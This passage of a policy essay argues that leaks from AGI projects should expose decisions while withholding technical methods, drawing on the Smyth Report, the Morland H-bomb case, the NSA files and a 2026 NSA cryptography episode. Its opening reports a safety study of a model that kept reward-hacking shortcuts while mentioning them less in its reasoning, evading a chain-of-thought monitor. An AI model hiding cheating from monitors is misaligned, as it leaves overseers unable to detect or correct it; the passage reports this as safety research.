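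Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), excerpted on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a model that learned to mention its shortcuts less often without giving them up. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words about such cheating became 61% rarer in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 112 unmentioned shortcuts at the start there were about 459 at the end, and a monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed about four times as many.

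In a comparable run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before after its reasoning was hidden from the training process, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and produced no model that Google released, so the numbers may not carry over to larger systems.

These few sentences contain most of what a legislator would need. They explain what went wrong and why it weakens monitoring, and a legislator who read them would know to ask any other project whether training had ever penalized its system's written reasoning. They don't include the training tasks, the size of the penalty or the code, so nobody could build a model from them. Someone who wanted a system to conceal its cheating might learn the general idea, but OpenAI researchers had already published a similar result in March 2025. An equally detailed leak from a classified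 project would therefore have added little harm.

Google's case was fairly easy because the penalty was a mistake and wasn't the source of the model's abilities. A design that makes a system more capable may also make it harder to monitor. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models (TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). Safety researchers said that Astra reasoned less in visible text. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

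The public concern, that OpenAI's new model does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, can be stated without naming the technique. The name probably gave away little, since academics had published work on recurrent depth in early 2025. But even without the name, a rival would learn that a leading laboratory thought unreadable reasoning was worth using. In a classified project, that statement would be a contested case, and a page explaining how the technique worked would clearly be off limits.

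### What the US government published in 1945

The US government drew a similar line itself after Hiroshima. On August 12, 1945, it released the Smyth Report, in which the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth described the Manhattan Project. Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the project's head, General Leslie Groves, had written rules for what could go in. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, lists three categories:

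- The information was important for understanding the project as a whole, or scientifically interesting and likely to help American scientists.
- Competent scientists generally knew it already, or could deduce it from what they knew and the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on producing bombs, or 15 competent people, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

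Quist says an item had to meet at least one condition in each category. The wording he reproduces has "or" between the last two categories, which would allow more items to qualify. Under either reading, the rules excluded information about how to build a bomb.

The college laboratory rule is an early attempt to measure marginal harm. It allowed officials to publish facts that other countries would soon discover for themselves. An AGI insider should be more careful with this argument, because Smyth and Tolman could consult people across the whole project, while an engineer in one compartment may badly misjudge what a rival already knows.

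Smyth first planned to write the history without regard to secrecy and remove the secrets later. According to Wellerstein's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), the Los Alamos chapter then lost its material on weapon design, metallurgy and much of the chemistry, but kept the basic nuclear physics. The plutonium works at Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources, received two paragraphs. Smyth later recalled, in a piece published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, that Tolman checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph.

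Despite that care, the first printing mentioned that fission by-products could poison a reactor and stop it from working. The government removed the passage from the next edition, but Soviet translators noticed the deletion and inferred that the problem mattered. Redaction can also fail the combination test if readers can compare two versions.

Officials also withheld information that could not have helped anyone build a bomb. Groves wrote in his foreword to the *Smyth Report*, reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, that he saw no reason to keep the project's administrative history from the public. Yet Smyth had to delete criticism of the choice of Los Alamos as a site. The Franck Report of June 1945, a much more important document, stayed secret until 1946. In it, scientists on the project asked the government not to drop the bomb on Japan and warned of a nuclear arms race, as Morland (1999)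 recounts in *The Holocaust Bomb*. Americans could therefore read about the physics of fission months before they could read that some of the project's own scientists had objected to using the bomb, whereas by the norm proposed here the Franck Report should have come out first.

Smyth argued for publishing on democratic grounds. He thought citizens were responsible for national policy and had to be informed, and that engineers and scientists could explain whatever other citizens couldn't follow. Groves wanted a public account partly so that thousands of returning staff would know exactly how much they could say. He also asked Smyth to name more people, because he feared scientists seeking credit might give away secrets.

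In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to lead a committee on what other information to release. The committee doubted that hiding scientific information could strengthen the country over the long term. It thought secrecy might be justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the United States disastrously after perhaps twenty. It also expected the balance to change as general knowledge advanced. This applies to AGI too, since a training method that deserves protection this year may be in textbooks in three years. But one of the committee's reasons for keeping information secret was that disclosure could weaken the American position in international discussions. A government could use that reason to hide almost any embarrassing decision.

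### The hydrogen bomb article

The best argument against keeping methods secret comes from the case of Howard Morland, who in 1979 wrote an article for *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance, and he did his research by comparing encyclopedia drawings, interviewing scientists and taking unclassified tours of bomb factories. The government asked a court to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, wherever it comes from.

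Morland (2005) gives four reasons for publishing: he wanted to promote disarmament by showing the bomb as an ordinary industrial product, he expected the article to do no harm, he expected the Constitution to protect him, and he hoped to challenge the Act in court. His broader complaint was that the design secret shut critics out. He writes that it had served the weapon designers as a password for nearly three decades: "If you didn't know it, your opinion didn't count."

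Warren granted the injunction against the article, finding "no plausible reason" why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in building a hydrogen bomb, though he didn't think it would let anyone build one in a basement. He also distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers, which described events at least three years old. His main reason was that a wrongful ban would seriously damage press freedom but people could later correct it, whereas a wrongful publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

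The government dropped the case that September after a Wisconsin newspaper published another amateur's account of the design, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November. A month later Morland published corrections. He had thought that gamma rays carried energy from one part of the bomb to the other, but X-rays did. If an anti-nuclear argument could be effective with a mistaken diagram, it didn't depend on the correct one.

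Morland credits activists with driving the contractors out of the business within a few years and closing the Rocky Flats bomb factory near Denver. But production there stopped after the FBI raided the plant in 1989 over environmental crimes. People could campaign against the factory without knowing how the bomb's parts worked together if they knew what the factory made, who ran it and what it released into the air and water.

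Morland was right that officials can use technical secrecy to avoid questions about policy. When Representative Ron Dellums sent the Energy Department some of Morland's questions about plutonium production, the department classified the questions. An AGI project could similarly dismiss its critics as people who don't know how the system works. But publishing the method is a poor remedy. Independent experts with access to the system could tell the public whether the project's answers were sound, much as Smyth expected scientists to do for the atomic bomb.

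The harm that officials predicted has been hard to find. Morland pointed out that years after publication, the only acknowledged thermonuclear powers were still the same five as in 1979. No public evidence connects his article to North Korea's 2017 test of what it called a hydrogen bomb. But a bomb design is of little use without nuclear materials and a large weapons industry, so the mild outcome is weak evidence about the effects of leaking weights or training recipes.

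The government also disclosed technical information when it responded to the article. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct, which nobody could have deduced from public sources. Morland used material that surfaced during the case to correct his diagram. Before exposing an uncertain technical claim about an AGI project, an insider should consider what officials might confirm by reacting to it.

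### The Q* reports

In November 2023, a news story about who should control a powerful AI also hinted at how to build one. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, and he returned within days. On November 22, Reuters reported that several researchers had earlier written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Its unnamed sources mentioned a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). They said the new model could solve schoolchild-level mathematics problems when given vast computing resources, which made some researchers optimistic about its future.

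Reuters had not seen the letter. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received one and that research progress had played no role in the dismissal. When The Verge later asked Altman about Q*, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak", a phrase that suggested the project was real.

The claim about the letter was governance information. If true, it was important because it bore on whether the board had been warned before it acted. The mathematics result was capability information, while the code name and the mention of vast computing resources were clues to the method. The Information also reported that OpenAI researchers had been trying to improve models' answers by giving the models more time and computing power for each answer. Outsiders guessed that the code name combined Q-learning, a way of training systems by reward, with A*, an algorithm that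 searches for the best path.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, two months after Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry. OpenAI said it had trained the model to work through problems in a long chain of thought, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model's accuracy improved with more training and with more time to think. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, and a description of its training. That was 14 months after the Q* story but only four months after o1-preview.

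The hint about using more computing power on each answer was broadly right, but it probably saved rivals little time. OpenAI had published research in May 2023 on rewarding each correct step of a mathematical solution, and other laboratories were already working on planning and reasoning. The guess about A* may have misled people, since DeepSeek reported that its experiments with a different kind of search had not worked well. The release of o1-preview gave everyone much stronger evidence that the approach worked than an unnamed source's remark about school mathematics had.

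The story did little for accountability either. Nobody published the letter, so outsiders couldn't tell what the researchers had warned about or whether the board had read it. Supporting the charge required the text of the warning, with any technical passages removed, and some evidence that the board had received it, but not the code name or the computing resources.

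## Whether leakers, journalists and governments would respect that line

For a norm of exposing decisions but protecting methods to work, insiders would have to choose documents carefully, and journalists would have to spot dangerous details in a field that few of them understand. Officials would have to resist calling every embarrassing fact technical. The norm would also fail if foreign spies obtained what the insiders and journalists held back.

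### The temptation to copy everything

A frightened insider may not have time to choose which documents to leak. An engineer who spent a minute on each of 50,000 files would need about 104 eight-hour days, and the project's access logs would record all that reading. Copying all the files might take minutes. A full archive would also help the engineer answer a charge of quoting selectively.

Snowden gave reporters tens of thousands of documents and asked them to make many of the decisions about what the public needed to see. That was defensible for files about surveillance, because editors understand the danger of naming an agent or a target, but it would be a bad way to handle an AGI project's files. An engineer who gives reporters an archive containing a training recipe has broken the norm, however careful the newspaper is afterward.

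Motives affect the choice too. According to FAS's *Leaks, National Security, and Freedom of the Press*, Gary Ross's book *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, published by an American intelligence university, describes a wide range of motives among leakers and the reporters who seek out their material. Ross finds some of these motives defensible and others not. An engineer who wants to prevent a disaster has good reason to leave out the recipe. One who wants to humiliate the director may pick whatever will cause the most alarm, such as what the system can attack, and a reporter racing a competitor may want to print it. But an editor can check each passage against the norm without knowing the leaker's motive.

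### When a newspaper should hold back

Journalists have taken no oath of secrecy and hold no government post, so two of the main reasons against leaking don't apply to them. Boot (2019), in *Leaks and the Limits of Press Freedom*, still argues that they aren't entitled to publish everything they receive. On this view, individuals should be free to say even foolish things because self-expression matters in itself, but press freedom is valuable only because it keeps citizens informed. Boot therefore thinks press freedom should not protect an article that would do the public interest more harm than good, even if every document in it is genuine.

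American legal scholars tend to set a lower bar for publication. According to Boot, they think the press may publish official secrets unless doing so would cause "likely, imminent, and serious harm" to national security. That test works well for a warship's position but poorly for a training method. A rival might need three months to train a system with a leaked method, so the harm could be likely and serious without being imminent. Boot's test doesn't require imminent harm, although an editor applying it would have to weigh harms that specialists dispute.

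Boot also compares newspapers that check material before publishing it with online outlets that publish first and let readers judge whether it is true. BuzzFeed did the latter in 2017 with a dossier of unverified claims about Donald Trump and Russia. Publishing first is never acceptable for a file that may contain a training recipe, because an outlet can correct a false allegation later but can't make a published recipe secret again.

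### The NSA files, a delayed story and the WikiLeaks cables

Newspapers kept most of the dangerous details out of their stories about the NSA files. On September 5, 2013, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported that the NSA had found ways around much of the encryption in everyday use, partly by weakening public standards. Intelligence officials had asked the *Times* and ProPublica not to publish, because targets might switch to better encryption. The editors removed some specific facts and published the rest.

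The story still gave experts a clue by mentioning a flaw that two Microsoft researchers had found in 2007. The *Times* soon named the standard, a method of generating random numbers. Within days the US standards agency advised people to stop using it. The clue helped defenders more than attackers because the suspected back door worked only for someone with a secret key. By contrast, anyone who finds out how to exploit a flaw in a cipher's mathematics can do so.

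Careful, experienced editors also make mistakes, even with the kind of secret they understand best. In January 2014 the *Times* blacked out parts of an NSA slide, but readers could copy the hidden text, which exposed an employee's name and a target in Iraq.

Talking to officials before publication can lead a newspaper to hold back too much. In the autumn of 2004, the *Times* had a story that the NSA was eavesdropping without warrants on Americans' international communications. The White House argued that publishing it would help terrorists, and assured the editors that government lawyers were satisfied the program was legal. It did not tell them that Justice Department leaders had been ready to resign over part of the program in March 2004. The *Times* held the story for more than a year, through a presidential election, and published it on December 16, 2005, when one of its reporters was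 about to reveal the program in a book.

The editors would have done better to ask officials which details would cause harm, and to judge for themselves whether the public should know about the program. If a dangerous launch is a week away, an editor might give officials a day, rather than a year, to object to particular sentences.

Consulting officials can also expose the source. In 2017 The Intercept showed the government a copy of a leaked NSA report to verify it. Investigators saw a crease suggesting that the report had been printed, found that six people had printed it, and discovered that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. She received a prison sentence of more than five years. A reporter can reduce this risk by reading officials the facts instead of sending them the document, but in a small compartment the facts alone may identify the source.

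WikiLeaks began with restraint and then abandoned it. In November 2010, WikiLeaks and five newspapers started publishing selections from a set of 251,287 American diplomatic cables, with vulnerable people's names removed. Copies of an encrypted file with the full set were already circulating online. In February 2011, two *Guardian* journalists printed the password in a book, believing it had expired. By late August outsiders had connected the password to the file, and on September 2 WikiLeaks published every cable unredacted. WikiLeaks blamed the *Guardian*, and the newspapers jointly condemned WikiLeaks.

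Both made serious mistakes, and once strangers could open the file, nobody could hide it again. But WikiLeaks' decision made the names far easier to find. The case also shows how the risk grows with each copy. If ten organizations hold an archive, and each independently has a 3% chance of losing control of it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

Foreign intelligence services would work hard to raise those odds. In August 2013 British police stopped David Miranda, the partner of one of Snowden's reporters, at Heathrow airport and seized drives that held about 58,000 encrypted British intelligence documents. Officials said he was also carrying a password for one of the files. A foreign service could try to get similar material through burglary or bribery. No newsroom could reliably protect an AGI's weights from a determined state, so giving them to even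 the most responsible editor would be an enormous risk.

### The NSA cryptography episode of December 2026

The closest recent test of the norm came in December 2026, when the public learned that the NSA had been quietly slowing AI research, but not how AI systems had found the mathematical weaknesses that worried the agency. There is no evidence that the people who spoke to reporters broke the law. Private companies made the discoveries, so some sources may have only breached a contract, and others may have had permission to talk.

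Private talks between the companies and the government began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google largely stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026).

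Anthropic had been more open earlier in the year. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. In effect, the company was already judging each finding by its content.

Outsiders noticed the silence about cryptography before anyone leaked. On October 22, Birch (2026) asked in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* why OpenAI's list of 376 mathematical papers included no cryptography. By November 28, people were speculating that the laboratories had results too dangerous to publish. Cook (2026) mentioned this speculation in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* and gave a reason to doubt it. There were also more extreme rumors that AI was about to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with an easily checked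 answer is also easy to solve.

On Monday, November 30, The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused work on possible cryptographic breakthroughs. Anthropic published a different result that day, a theoretical attack on some newer encryption standards. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Some of the later confusion came from people mixing up the two.

On Wednesday the NSA publicly urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Eight technology companies backed the call. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other federal offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security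 experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged.

The *New York Times* reported on Thursday that the NSA had asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). British officials confirmed the same day that there was an undisclosed discovery. On Saturday, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement admitting that they had separately found weaknesses (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name an algorithm. They said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when" and would not publish their methods or exact timelines.

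Two more leaks on Sunday were about how the government was using its power. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows them, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, and a right to see significant findings first. A citizen could hardly judge how the state supervises AI without these reports, and they contain no mathematics.

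The norm held that week, though perhaps only because it was never tested much. There is no sign that any reporter had the methods. The researchers who had them had little reason to leak them, since a mathematical attack doesn't show whether the NSA was right to ask for a pause.

### Is the existence of a weakness a clue?

A report that a government has stopped a line of research is also evidence that the research was working. Suppose a rival thought there was a 10% chance that American laboratories had found a serious weakness. If news of a pause is 80% likely when they have found one and 10% likely when they haven't, the rival should raise its estimate to about 47% (0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09)). The news could persuade the rival to put its best researchers on the problem, even though it contains no mathematics.

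The NSA itself gave the best clue about where to look when its advisory told organizations to check for encryption outside two approved lists. That day, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noted that the examples included all elliptic curves except two large ones, but not RSA, an older system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no great advance in quantum computing.

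In elliptic curve encryption, a public key is a point Q = kG, where G is a fixed point on the curve and k is a secret number. Anyone with k can calculate Q quickly, but the best published attack needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to work back from Q to k on a good 256-bit curve, and about 2¹⁹² on a 384-bit curve. An attack that greatly reduced both step counts might be practical against the smaller curve but not the larger one, which would fit the NSA's advice.

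Others reached similar conclusions within two days. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring, or had perhaps proved that factoring is hard. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) used the advisory, a notice from Google and a *Financial Times* report to narrow down what the weakness might be. None of them knows what the attack is, and they could be wrong about its target.

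A rival planning to study five families of encryption in random order would, on average, have reached the weak one on its third attempt. A correct tip would have let it start there and save two thirds of the work. The real saving was probably smaller, because any sensible code breaker would already have been studying the most widely used curves. The NSA could hardly have avoided giving this help, since organizations that can't switch to the new standards at once need to know which older ones are safest in the meantime.

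The leaks probably added little to this harm. The Information's story came two days before the NSA's warning, and the *Times*'s came a day after it. If the NSA would have issued its warning on the same date anyway, the first story gave rivals two days' extra notice at most. The story would have done far more harm if the government had planned to say nothing for a year, because rivals would have learned that there was something to find while banks and hospitals had no official advice about what to replace.

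An editor with the same story in October could have left out cryptography and reported only that the NSA had asked companies to stop a line of research. That would have exposed the NSA's use of power and removed most of the clue, but readers would have struggled to judge whether the request was reasonable.

Leaking a clue also does less harm once officials have spoken. Wang suspects that the NSA had known of the weakness since 2015 and kept quiet so that it could read other people's messages. This is speculation, and SMBlog attributes the agency's change of advice that year to something more ordinary, a new worry about quantum computers. If an insider had proof of Wang's theory, publishing it before December would have alerted code breakers around the world. Now, publishing only the dates and the decision to keep quiet would add much less harm.

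### What officials may call technical

Officials can defeat the norm by labeling all information about a technical subject as technical. The rules reported on Sunday could partly have this effect. One of Reuters' sources warned that some foreign cryptographers might find their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans couldn't, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

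Altman has a good argument for keeping an attack on common encryption secret for a while. That argument doesn't cover the number of models the administration has rejected, the legal power it used or the reasons it gave, because none of these would help anyone break a cipher. The NSA both breaks codes and protects them, and *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian as saying that nobody outside knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots." Having both jobs gives the agency an extra reason to hide a decision that serves one at the expense of the other.

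American rules already forbid officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. But the officials who would be embarrassed usually apply those rules themselves, so an independent reviewer with the power to release governance information would do more good. Ross suggests officials should talk to journalists early about the harms and benefits of publishing. According to the FAS summary, governments are unlikely to choose this over surveillance of their own staff, since they invested in tools for tracing leakers after WikiLeaks.

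### Up to ten years for either leak

The Espionage Act gives an insider little reason to leave out technical details. It covers information "relating to the national defense", which courts interpret broadly, and allows up to ten years in prison for each count of giving it to someone who isn't entitled to it. Both a training recipe and a memo about an overruled safety warning could qualify. The Act treats passing secrets to a foreign government more severely, and a separate section covers codes. But the Act makes no general distinction between exposing a decision and exposing a method, and judges usually don't let defendants argue that a leak served the public.

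Suppose an engineer expects about five years in prison whether they leak the memo alone or with the full test log. Leaving out the log takes effort, makes the accusation easier to deny and doesn't shorten the expected sentence. A conscientious person would leave it out anyway, but the law should also give less conscientious people a reason to do so.

Judges distinguish between leaks at sentencing. In 2021 Daniel Hale received 45 months for giving a reporter documents about American drone strikes. In 2024 Jack Teixeira received 15 years for posting hundreds of secret documents in an online chat group, with no wrongdoing to expose. This gives leakers some reason for restraint, but an insider can't know in advance which sentence to expect. Federal sentencing guidelines also recommend more time for leaking top secret material, so an official who marks an embarrassing memo top secret raises the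 likely penalty for exposing it.

Publishers face less danger than their sources. Boot wrote in 2019 that the US government had not prosecuted the journalists who published Manning's and Snowden's material, but days after the journal accepted his article, prosecutors charged Julian Assange with 17 counts under the Espionage Act. Three were for publishing documents that named informants, so prosecutors treated unredacted release as a separate wrong. Most of the other counts concerned obtaining secrets, which careful reporters also do. Assange pleaded guilty to a single conspiracy count in 2024, so no higher court ruled on where the line lies.

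### A defense that depends on what came out

A public-interest defense could give leakers a reason to release less if it depended on the content of the leak. Suppose it gave the engineer who leaked only the edited memo a 40% chance of acquittal. The expected sentence would fall from five years to three. If the engineer would lose the defense by also leaking the test log, doing so would raise the expected sentence back to five years.

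The best-known model is the Tshwane Principles, which 22 organizations issued in June 2013 after consulting more than 500 experts. They do not bind any government. They would protect officials who reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, abuses of office and dangers to public health and safety. The official must normally have tried internal channels first, must reasonably believe that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm, and must reveal only as much as is reasonably necessary. An official who did not meet these conditions could still ask a court to weigh the public interest.

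These rules would fit the safety engineer's case well. A director who launched a dangerous system would endanger public safety even if the order was lawful, and the engineer would lose protection by adding a test log that the accusation didn't need. The principles also allow states to withhold information about how weapons are made and what they can do, which would cover most of an AGI project's methods if the system had military uses.

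But the principles protect anyone who isn't a public servant, almost without conditions, from punishment for publishing classified information, whatever it contains. That makes sense for cables and memos, but for an AGI project it would let a blogger publish a complete set of weights supplied by an insider. Boot's view that press freedom is conditional supports an exception. A narrow one might cover only weights, complete training methods and working attack tools, and require prosecutors to prove that the publisher knew what the files were.

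Since 2001, Canada's secrecy law has included a public-interest defense for intelligence staff and others whom the law binds to secrecy for life. The leaker must have meant to expose a crime that someone committed, or was about to commit, while acting for the government. The court also considers whether the leaker revealed more than was reasonably necessary, how serious the crime was and how much harm the disclosure risked. Before the disclosure, the leaker must have reported the matter to a senior official and then to a review body without getting a timely response, unless the disclosure was necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

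The Canadian defense favors leakers who disclose selectively, but it probably wouldn't protect the engineer because the director's launch broke no law. It would better protect someone who exposed a minister for creating a secret loyalty in order to seize power. Legislators could cover cases like the engineer's by adding grave risks to life to the list of things a leaker may expose, as the Tshwane Principles do. No defendant appears to have been acquitted under the Canadian provision, so it is hard to say how much reassurance it offers.

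Such a defense might also encourage mistaken leaks, which is the danger Sagar sees in giving leakers more protection. The damage would be smaller if the defense excluded technical information, because most of the mistakes it encouraged would involve memos. A trial could reveal secrets too, since the jury would need to know roughly what the leaked pages contained. American courts can already replace classified evidence with summaries, which would often be enough to show whether a page described a decision or a method.

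The law alone can't make the government's promise believable. An engineer deciding whether to cut a page from a leak has to trust that a court will take the cut into account several years later. Prosecutors could help by publishing a policy of charging leaks of methods first and most heavily, though a new administration could abandon it.

### Experts who check documents without publishing them

Editors who can't tell which parts of a leaked document are dangerous can ask a specialist. In 2013 the *Guardian* brought in Bruce Schneier, who read hundreds of top secret NSA documents and helped its reporters work out what they meant. For a leak from an AGI project, two or three specialists might read the documents on a computer with no internet connection. They would tell the editor whether the documents looked genuine, whether they supported the accusation and which passages would help someone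 build or attack a system.

Several readers would catch more dangerous passages than one would. If three readers each spot a dangerous passage 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if each also wrongly objects to 20% of harmless passages, and the editor cuts anything that any of them objects to, about half of the harmless material will go too. That rule is reasonable for technical appendices, since the accusation seldom depends on them, but it would be a poor one for a memo about what the director knew.

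Such experts would be hard to find, because anyone who understands the newest training methods probably works for an AI company, owns shares in one or hopes to be hired by one. An expert with a clearance could lose it for reading a leaked file, and under the Espionage Act even one without a clearance could in theory be charged for keeping a copy. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by protecting experts who review documents for a newspaper, keep none of them and report any model weights they find.

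People who had seen some of the evidence vouched for the NSA's warning in December. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Prince also told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Valsorda thought RSA might be fine as a stopgap, and readers had no way to tell whether Prince knew more or was just being cautious. Prince's company also sells security services, so a panel with nothing to sell would have been more convincing.

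The public can check some technical claims without trusting anyone. If a laboratory says it can break a particular elliptic curve, outsiders can generate a test key Q and ask for the secret number k. Anyone can then check in a fraction of a second that kG = Q, where G is the curve's public base point, without learning how the laboratory found k. An AGI project could similarly prove some of its system's abilities by having it solve problems chosen by independent experts. But such a test can't show whether a director read a warning memo before ordering a launch. The experts would still have to examine the memo and the records of who opened it.
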